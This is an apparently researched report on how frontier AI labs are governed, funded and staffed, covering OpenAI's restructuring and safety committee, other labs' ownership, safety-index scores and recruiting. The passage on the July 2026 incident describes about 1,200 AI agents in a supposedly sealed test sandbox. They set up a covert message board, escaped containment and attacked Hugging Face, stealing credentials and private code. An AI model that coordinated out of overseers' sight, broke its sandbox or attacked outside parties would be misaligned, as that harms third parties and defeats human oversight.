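The final version took effect on 28 October 2025. It removed the caps but kept the nonprofit in charge of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

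| Who | Stake in October 2025 | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI's value reaches a set level | Appoints all directors and can remove them; can veto changes to the company's mission and certain large transactions |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | None | Can require safeguards or stop a release |
| Microsoft | 27% | Votes with the other shareholders |
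| Staff, former staff and other investors | 47% | Together with Microsoft, can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None | Can intervene if OpenAI breaks the terms |

The shareholders' right to remove directors is weak, because the Foundation can immediately appoint a replacement of its choice. Microsoft also held 36% of the shares the Foundation didn't own. If votes matched those stakes, the other shareholders could not have reached the two-thirds needed to remove a director without Microsoft.

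OpenAI's safety terms are unusually strict for a company with investors. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance its mission against shareholders' profits and other interests. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, and it protects them from liability to shareholders for doing so. The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds.

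The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. But at first every other Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on that board, so the Foundation could overrule the company only if nearly the same people overruled themselves. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, though D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him in 2023, is still on it.

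Fried and Reiter therefore think the restructuring changed little. OpenAI is still run by directors who choose their own successors, as it was in 2023. Fried told Gioino he doubts the present directors will "do anything crazy", but said a structure has to work for decades, including under their successors.

### How the terms have worked

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's sworn testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back. The power therefore exists in practice, but it isn't known which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI lost as a result. Getting management to accept a short delay is also much easier than what the board failed to do in 2023.

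In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, reviewed OpenAI's record on 20 commitments it had made to the attorneys general. The coalition rated five as met and presumed eight more were met, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The other four were uncertain, partly met or not yet due.

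The coalition doubted the safety commitment mainly because of an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. OpenAI had been testing models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack.

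Warning signs had appeared earlier. The agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The systems that monitor models' written reasoning did not run on these tests.

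These decisions were plainly about safety and security, so if the company's directors considered them, the charter required the directors to ignore profit. But it isn't known whether any of them reached the directors or the committee before the attack. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation afterwards. The committee's members all serve part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that it has its own staff to look for such problems.

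The coalition also criticised OpenAI's safety framework, last updated in April 2025. The framework did not describe the committee's power to stop a release or set out safeguards for models at the highest level of danger. When OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in hacking, it had to work out the safeguards while the model was nearly ready. In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a second, weaker framework to comply with laws in California and the EU. OpenAI can face penalties under Californian law for breaking the second framework, so it has a stronger legal reason to follow that one than the first.

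Soon after the review, OpenAI met one of its remaining commitments. The attorneys general had asked for a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, took that role on 9 September and joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by what they can verify.

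As a committee member, Christiano can question OpenAI's researchers on technical grounds, but nine other directors still sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment, adds that several directors have financial interests in OpenAI's business partners. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo, for example, own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with the attorneys general. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI.

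OpenAI's defence rests mainly on what it has done since the attack. It slowed its training in August and announced that it would update the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards. In November OpenAI brought in four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

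The assessments are a real response, and calling a model critically dangerous just before releasing it is commercially inconvenient. They also make it hard to argue that OpenAI simply ignores safety. But OpenAI began them voluntarily, as a pilot, and could end them. They also don't show whether the nonprofit's directors knew enough to step in before the attack, which is what the coalition asked.

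### Do the controls respond to the right events?

Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI's controls do slow the company down but respond to the wrong events. A committee can block a release because it is a formal step. Goldblatt worries more about commercial pressure that builds up without reaching such a step, demands from governments, and executives who act without asking the board.

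Goldblatt also thinks OpenAI used the public benefit corporation backwards. The law was written for profit-making companies that add a public purpose, and it protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose. Because OpenAI started with the purpose and added profit later, the law now protects its directors when they give up some of the purpose for profit. A court would struggle to find that they gave up too much, since nobody can measure how much a decision benefits humanity.

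This criticism is strongest for decisions outside safety and security, because the charter does not allow safety to be weighed against other interests. How many decisions fall outside depends on how widely OpenAI defines those words, and it has not published a definition. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise some safety question, which would give the committee a very broad veto. But if OpenAI counts only the final review of a model as a safety decision, most of its business falls under the rules Goldblatt criticises.

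The Hugging Face attack fits part of Goldblatt's argument. The damage came from choices about testing and monitoring inside the lab, well before anyone had to approve a release. The committee's authority extends to how OpenAI develops its models, so the rules were broad enough to cover these choices. If the committee did not know about them, the problem was that nobody was required to report them to it.

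Goldblatt's other test is the Pentagon's demand in early 2026 to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, which has the most elaborate controls in the industry, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute it partly to structure. They argue that the OpenAI Foundation used to exist to govern the company but now resembles the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which lets the drug maker it controls earn money and spends the proceeds on good causes. With the caps gone, the Foundation and the investors both gain from higher profits, so OpenAI can describe a military contract as income for charity.

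Fried and Reiter reject the comparison with Novo Nordisk because its foundation is supposed to make money for its beneficiaries, so its interests are largely the same as other shareholders'. OpenAI's Foundation has a mission that could require it to turn down profit. They are right about the legal documents, but the OpenAI Foundation's behaviour so far looks more like what Eldar and Ørberg describe. At the Musk trial, Taylor said that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research, that it was a "grantmaking organization", and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The Foundation's website also presents its work through three grant programmes.

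The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company it oversees. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) ranks it as the largest charity in the United States. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. If the committee stopped an important model, it could reduce the value of the Foundation's holdings and the money available for curing diseases. Directors who care about the charity's work might hesitate for that reason.

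A single Pentagon dispute involving two companies cannot show whether leaders or structures matter more. But it is evidence against the conclusion of *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up resolving conflicts in favour of their financial interest. Anthropic's refusal put a large amount of business at risk. The delays Kolter described at OpenAI were also exceptions, though small ones.

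### The plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* valued the company at $852 billion and quoted its statement that the listing "may be a while", because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Three weeks later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.

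In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave another reason, saying that OpenAI first had to deal with what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could work together (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, also reported that market conditions were not the cause.

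EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027 and trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. Altman spoke two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, so his safety explanation is plausible. The weak demand suggests that OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait.

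A stock market listing would bring in shareholders who never agreed to treat their money as a donation. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its power over the board, and the committee its rights, after a listing. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to reduce the rights attached to the Foundation's special shares, and the Foundation would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing. Most of the people who would decide for the Foundation also sit on OpenAI's board.

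## How are the other leading labs owned and paid for?

Most leading labs have no body like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation to guard their mission. If researchers at one of these labs think a model is too dangerous to release, their objection goes through their managers to whoever controls the company. How far it gets depends on who funds the lab and who holds the votes.

### Meta and xAI

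Meta funds its AI division from the profits on Facebook and Instagram advertising, so it doesn't have to persuade investors to fund each new model. The same profits paid for its 2025 campaign to hire researchers from rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, owns a small part of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes. Other shareholders can't outvote him if they object to his spending on AI.

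Anyone at Meta who wanted to stop a release would therefore have to convince Zuckerberg or an executive who answers to him. The outside experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised Meta's safety framework for giving the board no power over releases. Meta told the institute that it was drafting a procedure for staff to report catastrophic dangers, anonymously if they wish. The reports would go to a governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, all inside the company. Meta has enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it, which may make staff slow to trust the procedure.

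Control by one person can also help safety. No investor could remove Zuckerberg for shelving a model for a year, though nobody could make him shelve it either.

Musk's xAI was a benefit corporation for thirteen months, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The public learned only in 2025 that it had given up the status. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI still called itself a Nevada benefit corporation in court until at least May 2025, in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its own public purpose.

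SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 with its own shares, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. xAI's backers became shareholders in SpaceX, whose rocket and satellite internet businesses can now help pay for training. Musk runs SpaceX and held most of its votes before the merger.

Anyone inside xAI who raises an objection has to persuade Musk, and the company's rules give them very little support. The experts found that xAI's framework does not specify who decides on releases and sets up no advisory, audit or oversight body. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) adds that xAI's draft framework set specific capability limits beyond which a model would need stronger safeguards. xAI left these limits out of the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which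 exceeded the draft's limits in cybersecurity tests.

### The labs of OpenAI's former leaders

Neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati set up a separate body to oversee the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever tried to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell, and so no launch dates to meet or customers to lose. He started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. They wanted to go straight to building an AI that could do everything people can and would not threaten them. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), they planned to release no products along the way.

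SSI needs patient investors. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, and $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the second round. Nvidia invested again in July 2026, reportedly $5 billion, though the companies did not disclose the terms.

SSI's total funding is uncertain. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook's count of $7 billion before Nvidia's July investment. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still gave the same figure a month after that investment.

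SSI has no customers, but it does depend on suppliers. It had relied mainly on Google's chips, and it expects Nvidia's money and hardware to increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia also got a rare look at SSI's secret research before it invested. Sutskever has been chief executive since Gross left in 2025. If he came to think the work was too dangerous to continue, he would have to explain that to investors who have so far received nothing for their money. If one of his researchers thought so and he disagreed, the researcher would have no guardian to turn to. SSI's plan may be changing, since Globes reported that the company might soon show its first product.

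Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, which she founded in 2025, has taken a more usual path. It took an investment from Nvidia in March 2026 and released its first model, trained on Nvidia's hardware, in July. Press reports from 2025 said that it raised about $2 billion in its first funding round and that Murati's vote on the board outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. If that is still true, her board could not fire her as OpenAI's board fired Altman. The arrangement would protect her from investors who want quick profits, but also from directors who think she is wrong about a danger.

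### Discovery Loop and its supplier

Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. It raised $1.2 billion in its first round, which Dean announced on 2 December in *Our Seed Round* (2026). Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Alphabet and more than 200 individuals also took part, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

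Alphabet also supplies computing to the company, as Amazon and Google do for Anthropic. The company's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), announced the long-term partnership. Dean did not say who sits on the board, how many votes Alphabet has, or whether anyone outside the company can hold it to its purpose.

The company's purpose may not help someone who wants to slow down. Dean describes that purpose as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster", so if a director proposed a delay, colleagues could cite it in opposition.

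Discovery Loop is also automating research on AI itself. By December its AI agents had run more than 5,000 rounds of experiments meant to improve its models and the software they run on. Several of the Future of Life Institute's experts warned that similar work at Anthropic and OpenAI risked an irreversible loss of control. Discovery Loop has only 43 people, so it may pose less risk for now, but Dean's announcement did not mention safety.

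### DeepSeek and Z.ai

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026). He took no outside investment for three years. DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan in June 2026, of which Liang himself put in around 20 billion, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The round valued the company at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), so the other investors got only about 7.5% of it for their roughly 30 billion yuan.

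Liang told investors before the round that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and nothing else. That probably protects its researchers from demands for quick revenue, but it does not commit the company to caution. DeepSeek has not published a safety framework, so an employee with an objection would have to persuade Liang without a published framework to cite.

DeepSeek's need for compute has since made it more dependent on others. In October it raised nearly $16 billion more from investors that included powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) describes computing power as the main priority for the money and mentions earlier reports of a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Chinese government could already restrain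 DeepSeek through regulation, and state-backed shareholders may give officials a second way to influence the lab, whether to speed it up or slow it down.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, raised money from venture investors and local government funds, then listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By June its market value was $95 billion, more than DeepSeek's valuation at the time. MiniMax, another Chinese lab listed in Hong Kong, was worth $17.7 billion. A listed lab can sell more shares when investors are enthusiastic, but delaying a model may quickly hurt its share price. Managers who delayed a model because of a safety objection would have to defend that decision to shareholders.

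They would also have few written commitments to rely on. At an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Z.ai and MiniMax promised to publish safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither had. Z.ai still had none in June 2026. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts described Z.ai's deference to government guidance as "complete passivity".

### Does legal form predict safety scores?

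If guardians make a lab more careful, the labs that have them should publish better safety practices. Two comparisons allow a rough test.

For its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

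Stelling and colleagues, who worked for the nonprofit SaferAI, examined only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A vague phrase such as "may consider" earned fewer points than a firm promise.

| Company | Form | Future of Life Institute, 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
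|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | 0.88 | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of an ordinary company | 0.87 | No framework |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary company | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | 0.47 | No framework |
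| Mistral (France) | Ordinary company | 0.33 | No framework |

The two labs with guardians rank first and second in both comparisons. If form did not affect the scores, two particular companies would take the top two places about once in 36 times among nine companies, and once in 66 times among twelve. But the two results are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas.

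The institute also counts a company's structure as one of its indicators, which accounts for part of the match. That part seems small, because converting the letter grades to numbers and leaving out the whole governance area keeps the top four companies in the same order, although OpenAI then leads Google DeepMind by only about 0.1.

Corporate form explains much less about the other labs. Neither Google DeepMind nor Mistral has guardians, yet their grades differ by 1.68 points, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's differ by only 0.65. For whistleblower policies, the institute gave Anthropic 5.7 out of ten, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Since the institute's previous edition in 2025, Meta's grade has risen and xAI's has fallen, though both were ordinary for-profit companies throughout. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their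 own, so having guardians did not prevent this.

Even if guardians and better practices matched perfectly, the guardians might not be the cause. Founders who worry about AI may both set up guardians and publish more about safety, in which case the guardians might add nothing. Google DeepMind fits this explanation. Its founders had similar worries and failed to get an independent board, but it still scores highest in the institute's index among labs without guardians. The explanation works less well for xAI, because Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade.

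Anthropic and OpenAI are also both rich American benefit corporations under close public scrutiny. With only two such labs among nine, nobody can tell which of these features matters, or whether benefit corporation status has any effect without guardians.

Both comparisons also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are at the bottom of its ranking. Some companies may do more than they publish, and a company with a detailed framework may not follow it. The institute is also linked to Anthropic, its top-ranked lab, through Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute and was an early Anthropic investor. But outside experts did the grading, and Stelling and colleagues also ranked Anthropic first.

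A lab that changed only its legal form would provide better evidence. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, but it published its safety framework only afterwards, so there is no earlier version to compare. SSI, Thinking Machines Lab and Discovery Loop are not in either comparison, although their founders had worked within the structures of OpenAI or Google before choosing their own.

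## How do labs compete for researchers, and which are gaining them?

Sutskever, Murati and Dean could start their own labs because investors were ready to back them. Many other researchers who leave a frontier lab join a rival that already has chips and a large team, so a few companies keep bidding for the same people. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found that 9.2% of the staff at six leading labs work in human resources or recruiting, a larger share than at the big technology companies.

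### Pay and vesting

A top researcher's pay usually includes a salary, a signing bonus and shares, and the shares are often the largest part. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some OpenAI researchers can earn more than $10 million a year. To stop staff from joining Sutskever's SSI, OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus extra shares worth $20 million or more.

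Google and Meta can offer shares that researchers can sell on the stock market once they vest. Both companies have also shortened the vesting schedule for some AI researchers, who can sometimes sell their shares within months, according to Fortune (2026). Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive but gives recruits less reason to stay, since those whose shares have all vested forfeit none by leaving.

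Staff at private labs can get some cash by selling shares in tender offers. In October 2025, according to press reports at the time, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. But a private lab's shares are attractive mainly because of how much they might grow. Anthropic's valuation rose more than 28-fold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Each share gained less, because the company issued new ones along the way. Google's shares could hardly have grown as fast, because it was already one of the world's most valuable companies.

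Most of that gain went to people who joined Anthropic early. The company's valuation less than doubled between its May 2026 funding round and its first day of trading. Anthropic's new recruits now receive shares in a listed company, as Google's do, while OpenAI can still offer pre-listing shares.

Younger labs have trouble matching either kind of offer. Lilian Weng announced in July 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, making her the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that earlier departures from the lab had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages" to people who came back. Weng, however, said she was leaving because being a co-founder was harming her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information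 reported that she was returning to OpenAI.

Some researchers also feel they have to earn their money soon. They told Axios they expect AI systems to take over more of the work of improving AI, which would weaken their bargaining position.

### Meta's hiring campaign of 2025

Meta ran the most expensive recruiting campaign so far. It began after the poor reception of Llama 4, released in April 2025, led Zuckerberg to rebuild the company's AI division. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* both describe the investment as a way to recruit Wang and members of his team. The first specifies the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team.

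Zuckerberg also hired Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Daniel Gross, who was then running SSI. As part of the deal, he agreed to buy the venture capital firm the two had founded. At the end of June he combined Meta's AI groups into Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Meta then hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies. Ten came from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Meta also hired several people from the same team. It hired Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on language models, and then two people who had worked under him. It also hired three engineers from the team behind a Gemini model that had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence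 plans* (2025).

Meta's pay is harder to establish. Fortune (2025) reported that Pang's package exceeded $200 million, and Kan and colleagues write that Meta offered top researchers several hundred million dollars and sometimes more than $1 billion. Zuckerberg has called reports of nine-figure signing bonuses "inaccurate", according to Outlook Business' *Zuckerberg Says Autonomy & Access to Compute Power, Not Pay*. Both accounts can be true, because a signing bonus is money for joining, while a package can include several years of shares that the recruit loses by leaving early. The largest packages were rare, and none of the ten people from OpenAI received an offer of $300 million.

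Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said that Zuckerberg was personally offering researchers more than $10 million a year in cash, and that several had still chosen OpenAI or Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Menlo had invested in Anthropic, so Das had an interest in making this claim, but later reporting partly supports it. Axios reported in August 2026 that several of Meta's prized recruits had left quickly, some for OpenAI.

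Meta's models improved. In August 2026 the head of the testing firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Meta had a stronger model than any Google had released by then. The new researchers probably contributed, but Meta had also expanded its computing capacity very quickly, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from them. The campaign also raised costs for Meta's rivals. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had improved pay for some staff while Meta was making its offers.

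### Hire-and-license deals

Meta's investment in Scale resembles a hire-and-license deal, except that Meta bought a stake in the company instead of a licence. In a typical hire-and-license deal, a large company pays a start-up for the right to use its technology and hires the founders and the researchers it wants most. The start-up can pass the licence fee on to its shareholders and continue with the remaining staff. The buyer gets the team quickly, whereas competition authorities could take months to review a full purchase.

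Google used such a deal in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most language models. He and Daniel de Freitas had built an early chatbot at Google. Shazeer grew frustrated when the company held back from selling it, and the two left to found Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and hired both founders. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, writes that Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal.

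He became a leader of the Gemini project, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. Kahn presumes that he had by then served any time required to receive his full payment. Google also got the licence and other members of the team, but it kept the person it most wanted for only about two years.

Such deals have continued. Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding-tools start-up, as Huang and Woo report in *Tech Needs AI Talent From China and Other Countries*. In June 2026 Nvidia hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another inventor of the transformer.

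### Compute as a recruiting offer

Researchers can do little without chips, so labs also compete on how much compute each person gets. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that having the most compute per researcher helped Meta attract the best people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He said people he recruited used to ask how large their team would be, whereas AI researchers wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most chips (Windows Central).

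Google designs its own AI chips and has more computing power than almost any other company, yet its researchers complain of shortages. They compete for chips with Google's search engine and with cloud customers, including Anthropic and Meta. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in full, describes the case of Andrew Dai, then a Google researcher, who found that Gemini could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google, and left to start a company.

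Researchers at Google Brain used to receive credits to spend on chips, at prices that rose and fell with demand. They pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still reserves some computing for individual researchers, but less while it is training a large model. Dai said that one large training run in 2024 halted some research projects for about three months, and that some people gave up their work as a result. He said researchers who want more chips now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini.

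Google has also offered researchers compute to keep them. When Anna Goldie planned to leave DeepMind to start a company, Google offered her more computing power, but she left anyway. Her start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million, and she said it had since obtained about as much computing power as Google had offered, and that she no longer had to ask "10 layers" of managers for permission.

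Dai and Goldie now run start-ups that may recruit from Google, which gives them a reason to describe it as slow and crowded. But Pichai has also said the company is short of compute in the near term. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a CNBC report that Google allocates capacity years ahead but can change its priorities with little notice. According to the same report, researchers are frustrated that Google's cloud business sells chips to the rivals they are supposed to beat. Google says it has a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs with long-term research.

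### Freedom to publish and a stated mission

DeepMind long attracted academics by letting them publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month delay for some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive. The new rules made it harder to publish techniques that competitors could use or studies that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

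DeepMind may have lost researchers because of the rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where researchers work, who said DeepMind's hiring position worsened as it tightened the rules. But DeepMind was also turning from open-ended science to products at that time. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The timing alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

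By Zeki's count, 39% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep the methods behind their best models secret. This suggests that publishing was not the main issue for many of them. The freedom to publish may matter more to academics deciding whether to join DeepMind.

A lab's stated mission can also attract people who could earn as much elsewhere. Anthropic has recruited researchers who thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, and it has a reputation for open argument and giving researchers autonomy. But as a lab's shares become more valuable, its mission does less to select for people who share it. A source told Axios that Amodei was worried about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

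### Non-competes and trade secrets

DeepMind reportedly enforces noncompete clauses in Britain, which its rivals in California cannot do. The clauses bar some researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months after they leave, while they receive their normal salary but have no work to do. British courts enforce such a clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect an employer's legitimate interests, such as confidential information.

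Paying someone to stay idle makes sense because much of a researcher's knowledge of training loses value within months. A year away from a fast-moving field may harm the researcher more than losing the pay would. The clause can also discourage a rival from making an offer, since the recruit would not arrive until after the next generation of models.

California law voids most non-competes, so a researcher there can leave one lab and start at another almost immediately. Employers in the state rely more on trade secret law, which lets people change jobs but forbids them to take confidential information with them. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple code names to get confidential information from job candidates. Such cases are harder to win than non-compete disputes because the employer has to show that someone took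 or used a secret. If Google moves more of its AI work from London to California, its non-competes will cover fewer researchers.

### Which labs are gaining researchers

Two data firms have tried to measure the results of this competition. SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees were still at a lab two years after joining. It also counted moves between labs. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

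In August 2026, Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical staff. It calculated how many people joined each lab for every one who left, and how fast the labs had grown since 2022.

| Lab | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
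|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |

Both sources have gaps. People write their own LinkedIn profiles and may update them late, and Zeki may miss researchers who leave little public trace. SignalFire's 2026 report has no new retention figures for the labs, and its earlier figures cover 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic was small and most of its employees were recent hires. The figures for moves between labs are also hard to interpret, because a large lab has more people who could leave than a small one does.

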